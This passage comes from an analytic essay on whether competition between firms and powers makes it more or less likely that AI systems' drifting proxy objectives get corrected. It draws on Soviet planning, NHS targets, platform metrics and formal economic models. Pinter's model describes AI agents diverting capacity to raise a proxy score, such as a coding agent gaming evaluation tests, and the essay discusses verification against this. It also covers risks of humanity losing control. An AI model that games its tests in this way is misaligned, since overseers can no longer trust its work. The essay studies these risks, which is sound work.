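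Christiano asked why the subculture would win at all, since people who care about human welfare can also invest now and spend later. Critch answered that such people would often gain influence most easily by copying the subculture's firms or investing in them, so those firms would spread. He added that groups with one simple goal may cooperate more easily than groups with complicated values, an idea he took from the writer Wei Dai.

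Christiano disagreed, arguing that American widget makers that gave their discoveries to Chinese widget makers would do worse than American firms that sold theirs. Competition therefore rewards firms for profiting from their discoveries rather than for helping widget makers everywhere. Critch replied that automated firms negotiate quickly and creatively, so two of them could agree to charge each other lower prices if both gained. But firms that served people's interests could presumably make the same agreement.

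Copying explains how an advantage spreads, but not where it comes from. Dropping the check-ins is a more convincing source, because it does make a firm faster. If so, the case for a large early advantage depends on how much supervising AI systems slows a firm down, rather than on how much caring about people does.

### Long leashes and large powers

Shulman argued that competition is the main reason anyone would give a badly aligned AI system enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. This is closer to the five-premise argument than the Production Web is, because the system itself is faulty and competition explains why people tolerate it. But Shulman thought that systems that tried to help their users and didn't lie to them would remove most of the risk, even if competition continued, because honest AI advisers would warn governments and company leaders about what was coming.

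Shulman also doubted that every actor is too weak to be cautious. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced more than $40 trillion a year, and China more than $14 trillion. Such governments can force companies to obey them, and have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons than human extinction. He thought they were few enough to bargain with each other and rich enough to give up a lot while staying ahead of everyone else. He compared their motive to the one for avoiding nuclear war, in which the leaders would die too, rather than the one for fighting climate change.

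The growth formula shows how long a lead can last. Suppose a group of powers accepts a growth rate one fifth lower than its strongest rival's and starts with R times the rival's resources. The rival catches up once its economy has grown by a factor of R⁵.

| The group's initial lead | Rival's growth before it catches up | Time if the rival doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 1 | 32-fold | 5 years |
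| 40 to 14 (the American bloc and China) | 190-fold | Under 8 years |
| 100 to 1 | 10-billion-fold | 33 years |

Small countries and companies can't overtake the great powers for decades if those powers act together, but the American bloc acting alone has less than eight years before it could be overtaken. The proposal therefore depends on America and China agreeing, and if they did, they would almost be a single actor. Shulman acknowledged the balance of power could change if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

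Critch was less confident about such an agreement. He saw at least a 10% chance this century that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humanity died out. He saw at most about a 3% chance that a single power or system would take over the world. Shulman conceded that America and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

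### One-off, recurring and rising costs

A one-off correction hurts a firm least. If it stops growing for three months in an economy that doubles every year, it loses about 16% of its share and then keeps pace again. To argue that rivalry prevents even this, Critch's side would have to show that such a pause can bankrupt a firm, or that growth is accelerating and the firm can't catch up by copying its rivals. Christiano's side would have to show that one correction is enough, because if each new proxy also drifts from the intended goal and the firm has to pause for three months every year, it will have only 10% of its original share by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

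When the cost recurs every year, the size of c matters most. Christiano's argument requires c, including the cost of supervision, to stay at a few per cent, while Critch's requires it to be closer to a fifth, unless firms face thresholds that even a small cost would make them miss. Neither side offered a measurement, so the exchange doesn't settle the fifth premise.

Critch's case is strongest if supervision slows growth more as the economy expands. Suppose supervision lowers a firm's growth by 1% at first, and this figure doubles each time the economy grows tenfold. After 10,000-fold growth, the firm still has 71% of its original share, but after 10-million-fold growth it has about 5%. Critch's side would have to show that supervision depends on people who can't speed up, as in the boardroom example, while Christiano's side would have to show that AI systems can take over the checking with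 little loss of growth and without drifting from their own targets. Early trials could easily mislead both sides, because a firm that measured the slowdown in its first few years would find only the initial 1%.

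## Whether an actor without rivals would pay

An actor without rivals can bear a yearly correction cost that would make a firm with rivals fall behind. The fourth premise includes the further claim that the actor would choose to bear this cost. The record of real organisations with few or no rivals supports that claim much less well.

Suppose the insurer has a legal monopoly. Correcting its score costs $2.5 million a year and gets claimants the missing $76 million. If policyholders own the insurer and control its managers, correction is well worth the cost to them. If outside shareholders own it and a regulator has fixed the premium, correction costs the shareholders $78.5 million a year and wins them no customers. If the state owns it and ministers promote managers for closing 94% of claims without complaint, correction would lower that figure and hurt the managers' chances of promotion.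 All three insurers can afford to correct the score, but only the first has a clear reason to. Even the first has to find out about the low offers and work out which new score would lead to better ones.

### The quiet life

In a 1935 survey of monopoly theory, the British economist John Hicks gave a general reason to doubt that a monopolist would make the effort. He wrote that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life." Maximizing profit takes work and causes quarrels, and someone whose position is safe may prefer to avoid both.

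This preference could also slow drift. Managers who don't pursue every bit of profit won't pursue every point of a faulty score either, so a monopoly may drift less if its managers are unambitious. AI systems remove that protection, because training pushes the insurer's agents towards a higher score however ambitious the managers are, while the managers still have to correct the score.

Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, looked for this preference in American factories. In the 1980s, many US states passed laws that made it harder to buy a company against its managers' wishes. Such buyers often dismiss the managers, so the laws made managers' jobs safer. Each law covered companies incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were, so Bertrand and Mullainathan could compare factories in the same state and year whose parent companies were incorporated in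 different states. A local boom or slump would affect these factories alike.

Bertrand and Mullainathan found that wages rose at the protected companies, especially for white-collar workers. These companies closed fewer old plants but also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity and profitability fell. Their managers apparently used their freedom to avoid unpleasant or laborious tasks rather than to expand their companies. Correcting a target that everyone's bonus depends on is usually both unpleasant and laborious. Some of the slack did benefit people, but they worked inside the company, unlike the insurer's claimants.

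These companies were not lone actors, because the laws did not remove competitors who sold the same goods. *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?* (Giroud and Mueller, 2010) found that the same laws were followed by a significant fall in performance only in industries with little competition, which makes the evidence more relevant to a lone actor. But *Institutional and Legal Context in Natural Experiments* (Karpoff and Wittry, 2018) showed that many companies already had other defences against takeovers, and that some published findings about these laws change once researchers account for those defences.

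### Soviet output targets

The Soviet government had no competitor at home for about sixty years, yet its leaders repeatedly tried and failed to correct their targets.

Planners set most production targets in roubles, as the gross value of output at official prices, because industry made too many products for Moscow to count each one. Harrison (2002) explains in *Economic Growth and Slowdown* that these targets rewarded factories for making goods that nobody would buy and for wasting materials. A factory could also bring out a "new" product and bargain for a higher official price. CIA analysts found that Soviet statistics counted these hidden price rises as real growth, a problem that was particularly severe in machinery.

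Factories also hid what they could make, because planners based next year's target on this year's output. Suppose a factory can make 125 units and its plan is 100. If it makes 125, the director gets praise and a bonus, but the next plan is 125, which leaves no spare capacity for a month when steel arrives late. Missing a monthly plan by one percentage point could cost a director a bonus worth 20 to 50% of basic salary. If the higher plan raises the chance of a miss from 5% to 40% a month, a director with a 30% bonus loses about 10% of salary for as long as that plan lasts. A sensible director therefore makes 102 units and hides the remaining capacity.

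In 1965 the prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, announced the most ambitious attempt to change these incentives.

| Change | Fault it addressed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Targets for sales instead of gross output | Factories made unsaleable goods | Factories neglected needed goods whose official prices were too low |
| New wholesale prices, 1966–67 | Prices bore little relation to costs | A committee couldn't get tens of thousands of prices right even for one year |
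| Fewer and more stable targets | Good performance led to a harder plan | Ministries had brought the old controls back by the early 1970s |
| Factories could keep the wages of workers they shed, from 1967 | Factories hoarded labour | Planners later took the savings, and factories complied only on paper |

The switch to sales and profits would have worked better if prices had reflected what goods were worth. Because they didn't, a factory that pursued profit could easily make the wrong things. Planners then intervened again to get the missing goods made, which restored the old problems and led to new calls for reform. The economist Gertrude Schroeder called this cycle a treadmill. After further reforms in 1973 and 1979, Holzman (1982) wrote that it was too soon to judge the latest one, but he predicted that another would follow.

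So the leaders knew their targets were faulty, but not which targets would be better. They also didn't follow through on reform. Hewett (1984), in *Soviet Central Planning*, thought they sincerely wanted it but gave way once it began to hurt. Factory directors supported the general principles, then asked for an exception, usually to keep a subsidy. Moscow kept judging each ministry by its factories' output, so the ministries kept interfering in factories that were supposed to be independent of them.

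A thorough reform would have threatened secure jobs, stable prices and fairly equal incomes, which Hewett considered the core of what the system offered its people. He doubted that leaders could make such a reform acceptable without destroying the reform itself. The threat to these benefits was a real drawback of correction, unrelated to losing business to a rival.

The attempt to reduce hoarded labour failed for a different reason. At the Shchekino chemical works, managers cut the workforce by about 15% within three years and shared the saved wages among those who stayed. Output per worker more than doubled. By the early 1980s, the scheme officially covered 11,000 enterprises with 21 million employees. But once Shchekino had given up its spare workers, planners had no reason to keep the bargain, and nobody could hold them to it. They confiscated the savings. Morale and effort fell, and the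 plant was eventually reported to be failing. A lone actor has the same difficulty when it asks its staff to reveal a fault, because they have to trust it not to punish them afterwards.

Moscow often didn't know what its factories had made. *Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) uses court summaries and party investigations from 1943 to 1962 to study managers who added fictional goods to their reports. Buyers would notice immediately that the goods were missing, so the fraud usually needed their help. Local officials often joined in because their careers depended on the same figures. People who exposed fraud could expect retaliation from their bosses and little protection from Moscow. A Hoover Institution article describes a factory that reported output to Moscow for more than a year although its construction was far from finished.

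The government was not entirely without rivals either, since it faced powerful militaries abroad. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Gorbachev's Economy*, Leonid Brezhnev gave the armed forces a free hand for a massive build-up from 1964. That may have left less room for experiments in civilian industry. Foreign rivalry also produced one of the worst targets. In 1958, Nikita Khrushchev set out to match American meat consumption per person by 1965, which meant raising deliveries from 8 million to more than 20 million tonnes. The party leader of Riazan province promised huge increases, and other provinces followed. Officials slaughtered breeding stock and counted the same meat several times as it moved between provinces. The scandal broke in January 1961, and the Riazan leader shot himself.

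But most of the obstacles that Harrison and Hewett describe would have existed without the United States. A Soviet government without rivals would still have needed thousands of sensible prices, ministries that gave up control of their factories, and directors who told the truth. The Soviet record therefore counts against the idea that removing rivals is enough. It is weaker evidence about an operator with AI systems, because those systems might calculate prices far better than a committee could, but they would still depend on figures reported from below.

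### Waiting times in England

English hospitals are a milder case, in which pressure from the top clearly achieved something. England's National Health Service (NHS) is tax-funded and has no competitor for most of its patients. In the 1990s, a Conservative government tried to make NHS hospitals compete with each other, but ministers kept stepping in when a hospital was in danger of losing out.

From 2001, the government gave each NHS organisation in England a rating of up to three stars. The rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, with the most weight on a few "key" ones such as waiting times. Managers with poor ratings faced public shaming and could lose their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call this regime "targets and terror" and compare it with Soviet planning.

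The reported gains were large. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. By the spring of 2004 the share had fallen to 5.3%, although more people were using the departments. In 1999–2000, some ambulance services reached only 40% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. After the 75% target began to count towards the star ratings, even the worst services reached nearly 70%.

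Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar health services without star ratings, so they show roughly what would have happened in England without them. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of those on the waiting list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. None of the four services had serious rivals, but only England's, whose managers feared for their jobs, cut its long waits.

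Some of England's reported improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times, and some services recorded a suspicious number of journeys at just under eight minutes. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were sure of seeing them within four hours of arrival. Others put trolleys in hallways and called them beds. According to official figures, 96% of emergency patients were seen within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey recalled being seen that quickly.

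The worst harm occurred in care that the targets didn't measure. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by delaying and cancelling follow-up appointments, which didn't count towards it. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. This is the pattern in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, where the optimiser takes resources from whatever the proxy omits.

It is still uncertain how much of the gain was real. Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew, because nobody had systematically checked. Spot checks at 41 hospital trusts found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. If that rate was typical, false figures can hardly explain why year-long waits almost disappeared in England but persisted elsewhere. *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009) later argued that the targets had brought real improvements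 in care. Bevan had worked on secondment at the Commission for Health Improvement, which took over the ratings, and so knew the system from the inside but was not a detached observer.

The government's response bears most directly on the fourth premise. It could have paid for regular audits of the figures without losing patients to a competing health service. Instead it left what Bevan and Hood call an "audit hole". They mention a cynical explanation, that ministers preferred not to check the figures because an audit might undermine a reported success. When the government planned to replace the star ratings, it moved towards self-assessment, existing data and fewer hospital visits.

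Ministers did have political rivals, since an opposition party could replace them. Elections gave them a reason to cut waiting times and a reason not to find out that the cuts were partly false. During the 2005 campaign, an angry voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that some surgeries refused to book appointments more than 48 hours ahead because of a target to see patients within 48 hours. Blair seemed not to have known this, despite having a large staff of monitors.

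### YouTube and Facebook change their metrics

Soviet planners and British ministers relied on people to report on themselves. Internet platforms record directly what their users do, and they can test a new metric on a small share of users before adopting it. Platforms should therefore find it easier to correct a wrong target, and two dominant ones did change a metric at some loss to themselves.

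Until 2012, YouTube recommended videos largely according to how many views they were likely to get. This rewarded misleading titles and thumbnails, because a view counted even if the viewer left after a few seconds. In March 2012, YouTube switched its emphasis to watch time, the minutes people spend on a video. Cristos Goodrow, a vice-president of engineering at YouTube, wrote in 2021 that views immediately fell by 20%.

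The company accepted this loss, much as the fourth premise predicts. But views had been a poor proxy for YouTube's interests as well as its viewers', and the company also expected to gain. People who watch for longer see more advertisements, and YouTube hoped to win some of the hours people spent on television.

Watch time then proved to be a faulty proxy too. People can watch for hours and regret it, so YouTube began asking viewers in surveys which videos had been worth their time. Critics complained for years that the system promoted conspiracy theories, and in 2019 YouTube started to recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules or misinformed people in harmful ways. Researchers still disagree about how much of the audience for extreme videos came from the recommendations rather than from viewers' own tastes.

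Some of these corrections require little sacrifice. In John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters* (2018), Goodrow recalls that YouTube stopped recommending tabloid-style videos with shocking thumbnails. Watch time fell by half a percent within three weeks, but three months later it was higher than before the change. A company with strong rivals could probably have accepted that temporary loss too.

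Facebook's change had a more openly moral purpose. In January 2018, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the news feed would favour "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family over videos and articles that people consumed passively. He expected people to spend less time on the site. Later that month, he said that recent changes, including showing fewer viral videos, had already cut use by about 50 million hours a day. That is roughly two minutes for each of the site's 1.4 billion daily users. The company could easily absorb the loss, since its revenue still grew by 37% in 2018.

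The new metric gave a like one point, an emoji reaction or a plain reshare five, and a substantial comment thirty, according to internal documents that Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2021. Posts that made people angry did well. Facebook's own researchers warned that the metric gave too much weight to misinformation and abuse. A Polish political party told the company that the change had led it to shift its posts from about half negative to 80% negative. The documents also suggest a less noble motive for the new feed, because the company was worried about a decline in comments and reshares.

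It is less clear how much this harmed users' politics. In an experiment during the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues (2023) removed reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months. Those users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but their political opinions didn't measurably change.

As a remedy, Facebook's staff proposed that the company stop boosting posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. The company did this for posts about politics and health. In April 2020, according to the documents, Zuckerberg resisted extending the change to other subjects if it would noticeably reduce the interaction score. By then, Facebook had honest reports from its own researchers, a way to compare feeds with and without the fix, and plenty of money, but it was unwilling to let the score fall.

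Whether rivals explain that reluctance depends on how much competition Facebook faced. It was by far the largest social network in 2018, but it competed for people's time with YouTube and Snapchat, and by 2020 TikTok was growing fast. In November 2025, a US federal judge ruled that Facebook's parent company did not hold an illegal monopoly, largely because people treat TikTok and YouTube as substitutes for its apps. The episode supports the fifth premise if fear of TikTok kept Facebook from extending the fix, but it counts against the fourth if Zuckerberg simply cared about the score. The published documents don't show which is true. YouTube was also dominant only among video sites in 2012, and it made its change partly to compete with television.

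### Something to compare with

An operator that ran the whole economy could not compare its results with those of others, as all these organisations could. The English figures are useful because they can be compared with those from Scotland, which did things differently. Soviet leaders could see that western Europe was pulling ahead after 1973, whatever their own statistics showed. For 1980 to 1985, those statistics showed growth of 3.5% a year, while the CIA estimated 1.8% and the Russian economist Grigorii Khanin 0.6%.

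Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, makes a broader argument of this kind about cultures. In his blog and in a 2024 essay, *Beware Cultural Drift*, he distinguishes between practices that vary within a culture and norms that nearly everyone in it shares. A firm can try a new machine, and others will copy it if it works. But selection can act on a shared norm only between whole cultures, some of which must shrink or die out. Hanson thinks this selection has become weak in the past few centuries, because the world's many cultures have been merging into a few large ones, and war, famine and disease now destroy cultures much less often. Meanwhile, norms change faster. Like a species under weak selection, a culture can then pick up harmful habits and keep them. His main example is the fall of birth rates below the level that keeps a population stable.

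If Hanson is right, a lone actor might be less able to correct its norms than actors with rivals, because nobody else would survive to show that those norms were a mistake. It might never notice that its norms had drifted, let alone spend resources correcting them.

One reply is that selection between cultures also works through a proxy. It favours whatever spreads, and a culture can spread by conquest or by keeping women out of school. People who have two children when they could have had six may be getting what they want. Hanson answers that groups with large families, such as the Amish, will gradually replace them, so their values will disappear whether or not those values were good. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that stronger selection would bring a culture closer to what its members want, which is the standard that matters for proxy drift.

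A lone actor can also create comparisons deliberately. A monopoly insurer could divide the country into ten regions, score its agents differently in each, and have outside adjusters recalculate a sample of claims in every region. Soviet planners could have made a similar comparison when they phased in the 1965 reform. But according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, a Soviet text on the reform, the most efficient enterprises moved to the new system first, so their higher profits were weak evidence that it worked. The insurer could avoid this problem by assigning scoring methods to regions at random.

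The regional managers might still compete with each other for promotion. The provinces that reported imaginary meat all belonged to one state, but their leaders were rivals for Khrushchev's favour. A lone actor therefore needs to keep its comparisons away from the people and systems whose rewards could depend on them. Bevan and Hood give the example of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients. A statistical method applied to old records would have identified him in 1988, but they think a doctor who knew of the method would have kept the number of deaths below the level that raised an alarm. An insurer that reopened 2,000 claims from three years ago would likewise get figures that its agents had never learned to influence. This would stop working once someone used the results to train the next version of the agents.

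## Models in which competition restrains drift

The fifth premise is that rivals can't correct their targets without losing their position. In the two-firm game, this was true when customers went to the cheaper firm, but not when they left the firm that hadn't corrected its target. Two recent models suggest where pressure to correct might come from. In one, drift wastes capacity that a firm could have used profitably. In the other, customers can test AI systems before choosing one.

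### Wages and wasted capacity

Pinter models an economy of many small, identical firms. Each firm gives its computing capacity, A, to an AI agent, which uses an amount a for useful work and the rest, b, to raise a proxy score. A coding agent, for example, might use its computing time to pass evaluation tests instead of writing software that the firm can sell. The firm's owner then hires workers and combines their labor with the AI's useful work. The owner knows the agent's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity.

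The agent chooses b to maximise

m × Π(A − b) + ψ log(1 + b/b₀).

Π is the firm's profit, and m is the share of it that the firm expects to keep after a possible disaster. The second term is the proxy score. The number ψ is the weight the agent gives to the score, and b₀ determines how quickly further diversion stops adding much to it. The agent diverts capacity up to the point where

m × Π′(a) = ψ / (b₀ + b).

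The left side is the expected profit the firm loses when the agent diverts one more unit, and the right side is the score the agent gains. If the left side is already larger at b = 0, the agent diverts nothing, even though its objective is faulty.

Now suppose all the agents divert more. Firms then have less useful AI work for people to build on, so they want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until everyone has a job. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable at the margin, which gives each agent a reason to divert less. Pinter calls this price discipline.

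The effect is modest in the main numerical example. Labour receives 40% of output, and 1% more useful AI work raises output by 0.2%. If all agents halve their useful work, the wage falls by 13% and the profit from an extra unit of useful work rises by 74%. But that profit would have risen by 59% even at the old wage, because the first units of AI work are the most valuable to any firm. Most of the restraint therefore comes from diminishing returns, which a firm without rivals would also face.

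### Two stable outcomes

The disaster works against price discipline. If total diversion is X, a common loss occurs with probability

q = 1 − e^(−ξX),

where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. One firm's agent might break into other firms' systems, for instance, or disable software that they all use. Workers and owners everywhere then keep only a fraction ρ of their income, so m = 1 − q + ρq.

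The loss from diversion reduces profits but does not change the proxy score. For example, a coding agent that passed its tests in March keeps the credit even if the firm's income collapses in June. An agent that expects a lot of diversion elsewhere therefore expects useful work to earn less, so it diverts more itself.

If this feedback is strong enough, the same economy can settle at very different levels of diversion. In Pinter's example, ξ is 5 and a disaster destroys 99% of output. The table shows the three levels at which the agents' choices produce the diversion they expected. It lists output as a percentage of what the economy would produce with no diversion.

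| Capacity diverted | Chance of disaster | Output before any disaster | Output people can expect to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| 35% | 83% | 92% | 17% |
| 87% | 99% | 66% | 1.5% |

The first and last rows are stable in a limited sense. If the agents start with a slightly wrong expectation of diversion and keep replacing it with the diversion it would lead to, they return to the same row. If they start near the middle row, they move away from it. Pinter doesn't model how a real economy would get from one row to another.

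There can be only one outcome if

ξ(1 − ρ)(A + b₀) / (4(1 − γ)) < 1,

where γ is the 0.2% response of output to useful AI work, written as 0.2. In the example, the left side is 1.7. If a disaster destroyed half of output instead of 99%, it would be 0.86, and the agents would divert about 2% of capacity. The feedback also disappears if the agent's score suffers from a disaster as much as profits do. The agents would still divert some capacity, and the disaster could still happen, but fear of it would no longer make diversion more attractive.

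Price discipline depends on wages, and an AI-run economy might employ few people. In another example, Pinter lets AI take over tasks until labour's share of tasks falls from 65% to 55%, while firms keep the same computing capacity. Wages fall by 11% and have less effect on the agents' choices. Diversion nevertheless falls from 11.4% of capacity to 6.6%, because AI can do more kinds of useful work and earns more from it. Firms could undo this improvement if they responded by installing more AI.

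### Paying for verification

Owners in the model can also pay for verification that reduces ψ, such as hidden tests that a coding agent can't prepare for. This verification counts as correction in the five-premise argument, and firms with rivals buy it. A firm that verifies more gets more useful work from the same capacity, so correction raises its income instead of driving its customers away. The fifth premise fails here because drift hurts the firm that tolerates it. The insurer, by contrast, gained from drift, since its agents' low offers saved it $76 million a year.

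When firms share a risk of disaster, they may buy too little or too much verification. Each firm's verification lowers the risk for everyone, and because part of that benefit goes to others, firms tend to buy too little. Competition for workers has the opposite effect. When all firms verify more, they all have more useful AI work and compete for the same workers, so wages rise and each firm gains less than it expected when it made its decision. Without the shared risk, firms would buy slightly more verification than is best for people overall.

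Firms spend too much on computing capacity and too little on verification. If they all moved a little spending from capacity to verification, useful output would hardly change, because better control would make up for the smaller capacity. But the agents would divert less, so the risk of disaster would fall and people would be better off. This holds for small changes from the firms' own best choices, as long as the feedback from risk is too weak to become self-reinforcing.

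Competing owners may also install too much AI, since each ignores its effect on wages and on the common risk. In one example they install 1 unit of capacity each, when 0.86 would be best for people. In an economy with two sectors, however, installing more AI can make people better off. If device makers install more, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce, so the price of software rises and software agents return to useful work. Pinter varied the weights on the proxy scores in 27 ways, and in 25 of them a small expansion of one sector made people better off.

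### One controller for many firms

So far, each agent has been too small to affect wages or the risk of disaster. If many firms rent their agents from one provider, a common controller could direct them together. Suppose each controller runs a share α of all firms. Its condition for diverting capacity is

ψ / (b₀ + b) = m × (γY/a) × [1 − ℓα + α(1 − ℓ)ea/γ].

Y is output, ℓ is labour's share of it, and e is the proportional fall in m caused by one more unit of diversion. With very small controllers, the bracket equals 1 and the condition is the same as before. A large controller also takes into account two effects on its own clients. Useful work bids up the wages they pay, which makes diversion more attractive and gives the term −ℓα. Diversion puts all their income at risk, which makes it less attractive and gives the last term.

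Either effect can outweigh the other. In the example with the 99% disaster, the bracket for a single controller of all firms is about 15 when the controller diverts nothing. Useful work is then worth so much more than the proxy score that the controller would not divert anything.

In a milder case, Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, for plausible values for 10,000 imaginary software firms over a year. The central answers imply a single outcome each time, with 1% to 6.6% of capacity diverted and a 0.1% to 1.3% chance of a common loss. These figures are illustrations of the model, not measurements. The low diversion comes largely from the values the AI models gave, and the risk of disaster adds at most 0.13 percentage points to it. The AI models also described 36 fuller scenarios, and in two of these the chance of a common loss was 68% and 83%.

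In one of the central assessments, separate agents divert 2% of capacity and a disaster costs people 10% of their income. With the same values, the condition above implies that a single controller would divert about 45%, because low wages would protect much of its clients' profit and the disaster would be too mild and too unlikely to deter it. Having several controllers would then greatly restrain drift. The single controller here is an AI system with a faulty objective, unlike the lone actor in the fourth premise, who is assumed to want the fault corrected.

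### Choosing among misaligned models

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026), drift is restrained mainly by customers' choices, which play no active part in Pinter's model. A customer who needs advice can consult several AI models, each from a company with its own interests. None of the AI models has to be well aligned with the customer, but their biases must be able to cancel out.

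Let u(a, y) be the user's payoff from action a when the true state of the world is y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be the payoff to model i. The condition is that there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and every state. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull of the models' payoffs. Apart from the constant, the user's payoff must lie within ε of it.

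Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose AI advisers come from drug companies. Suppose half the patients need drug A and half need drug B, and the models can identify which drug a patient needs but the doctor can't. The doctor gets 10 points for prescribing the right drug and none for the wrong one. Each model also earns points for the patient's health, plus 14 more whenever the doctor prescribes its own company's drug.

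| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's payoff | Model A's payoff | Model B's payoff | Models' average, minus 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 10 | 24 | 10 | 10 |
| A | B | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| B | A | 0 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| B | B | 10 | 10 | 24 | 10 |

The last column matches the doctor's payoff exactly, so the condition holds with equal weights and ε = 0, although both models are badly biased. With no competitor, model A would recommend drug A to everyone, and the doctor would average 5 points.

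Now suppose the doctor tests both models and uses the better one. While the doctor uses model A, which always recommends drug A, model B averages only 5 points. If model B's company makes it recommend the right drug every time, the doctor switches and model B averages 17. The company gains by making its model honest, even though it would rather sell drug B to everyone.

The same reasoning rules out every other dishonest outcome. Whenever the doctor gets less than 10, the models' average payoff is also lower than it would be with honest advice. At least one model would therefore gain by giving honest advice, which the doctor would choose. Once both are honest, neither can attract the doctor with worse advice.

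Collina and colleagues prove that in every equilibrium of this kind of market, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned model. A similar result holds when the user consults all the models before each decision, as long as a perfectly aligned model could teach the user which action is best.

Having several models is not enough. In another of their examples, a judge hears from a prosecutor's model and a defence model, and two-thirds of defendants are guilty. If each model ignores the other, the prosecutor's model reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default. The defence model calls all the innocent defendants and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge gets a third of the verdicts wrong, even though the two models' payoffs add up to the judge's. If the models took each other into account, the judge would get every verdict right.

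### When the models share a bias

Suppose both medical models also gain 5 points whenever the doctor orders a scan, perhaps because both companies trained them on ratings from patients who like being scanned. The doctor loses 2 points when a scan is unnecessary. The models lose those 2 points too, because their scores include the patient's welfare, so each gains 3 points overall. The doctor would choose a model that stopped recommending unnecessary scans, but that model would lose 3 points per patient. Both models can therefore keep recommending them, and the doctor gets 8 points instead of 10.

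Adding ten more models with the same 5-point bias towards scans would not remove that bias, because every weighted average of their payoffs would include the same 5 points. Competition still removes the bias towards each company's own drug, because each company favours a different one.

The companies in this model value being chosen only for its effect on what the doctor does. If being chosen also brought in subscription fees, one of them might drop the scans to win the doctor's business, but only if the doctor could tell that the scans were useless.

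Collina and colleagues also show that a large enough group of models will probably meet their condition if each one's errors are independent and average out to zero. For two actions and two states, with payoffs between 0 and 1, 254 models are enough to bring ε to 0.1 with 95% probability. Models that learn from the same data, or from each other's output, are unlikely to have independent errors, and averaging would not remove the errors they share.

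Their experiments give the condition some support. An AI model rated 1,000 moral scenarios under a simple prompt, to represent the user, and again under 100 rewordings, to represent misaligned models. The best weighted combination of the rewordings had about 52% less squared error than the best single one. With real viewers' film ratings as the target, the reduction was 71% to 75%, but a simple average did worse than the best single version. The theorem holds even if nobody knows the right weights. However, it depends on the largest error across all actions and states, and these tests measured average error.

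The theory also makes strong assumptions about the user, who must know how each model behaves and draw the best possible conclusions from its advice. It has only one kind of user, so it doesn't cover a market in which some doctors want the scans.

### Bidding for people, and giving to them

The doctor has power over the models because they care about what the doctor prescribes. Mohseni (2026) asks in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* what competition does for people whom AI systems may no longer need. In the paper's model, several AI systems that don't care about people bid for the human population as a partner. Without human help, a system produces only a fraction θ of what it could produce with it. Each system will therefore offer people up to 1 − θ of the resources, and competition pushes the bids up to that limit.

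People get 1 − θ, which is 60% if θ is 0.4 and 5% if θ is 0.95. If AI systems need no help, people get nothing, however many systems are bidding. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or systems run by one developer, may bargain as a single party, in which case people might get less than 1 − θ.

Competition can also discourage AI systems that care about people from giving to them. A gift from one system satisfies every other system that cares about people, so each would rather another one gave. In equilibrium, a system gives only if all those that care more have already given everything they have. If systems also grow in proportion to what they keep, the generous ones shrink relative to the rest. A single system that cares too little can then eventually push people's share down until they are no better off than before AI, or worse off.

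This result supports the fifth premise, although it is about gifts rather than corrections. Mohseni finds that penalties can protect the generous systems. If generous systems give up 10% of their resources, and inspectors take half the resources of any system they catch giving nothing, the inspectors have to catch at least one in five of the systems that give nothing to stop them from spreading.

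### Who sees the drift and who bears the harm

The models reach different conclusions about competition largely because they make different assumptions about who can see a fault and who suffers from it.

| Model | Who sees the drift | Who bears the harm | What competition does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinter | Owners know the agents' objective but can't control their work | The firm loses output, and everyone shares a disaster | Lower wages restrain diversion, and firms pay for some verification |
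| Collina and colleagues | The user knows how each model behaves | The user | Removes biases that cancel out, but not shared ones |
| Mohseni | Everyone knows what each side can offer | People in general | Raises people's share while AI needs them, but discourages gifts |

The insurer's household customers are in a worse position than the doctor because a household might make one large claim in twenty years, so it can't test how different insurers settle claims. An employer that buys cover for 10,000 staff could compare several hundred settlements a year and move its business if they were too low. Competition might then lead insurers to correct their agents' targets for large employers but not for households.

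It also matters who counts as the user. When an insurer chooses among AI companies' claims agents, the user is the insurer, not the claimants. If the theorem applied perfectly, competition between the AI companies would give the insurer agents that did exactly what it wanted, even if it wanted to pay out less.

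## Evidence from markets where quality is hard to see

An insurer's customers see the premium long before they see how it settles claims. Quality is hard to see in other markets too, and economists have measured what happened in some of them when competition increased. In England, competition between hospitals was associated with more deaths from heart attacks in the 1990s and fewer in the 2000s. In New York, garages were more likely to pass polluting cars in emissions tests if they had rivals nearby.

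### How bad conduct spreads

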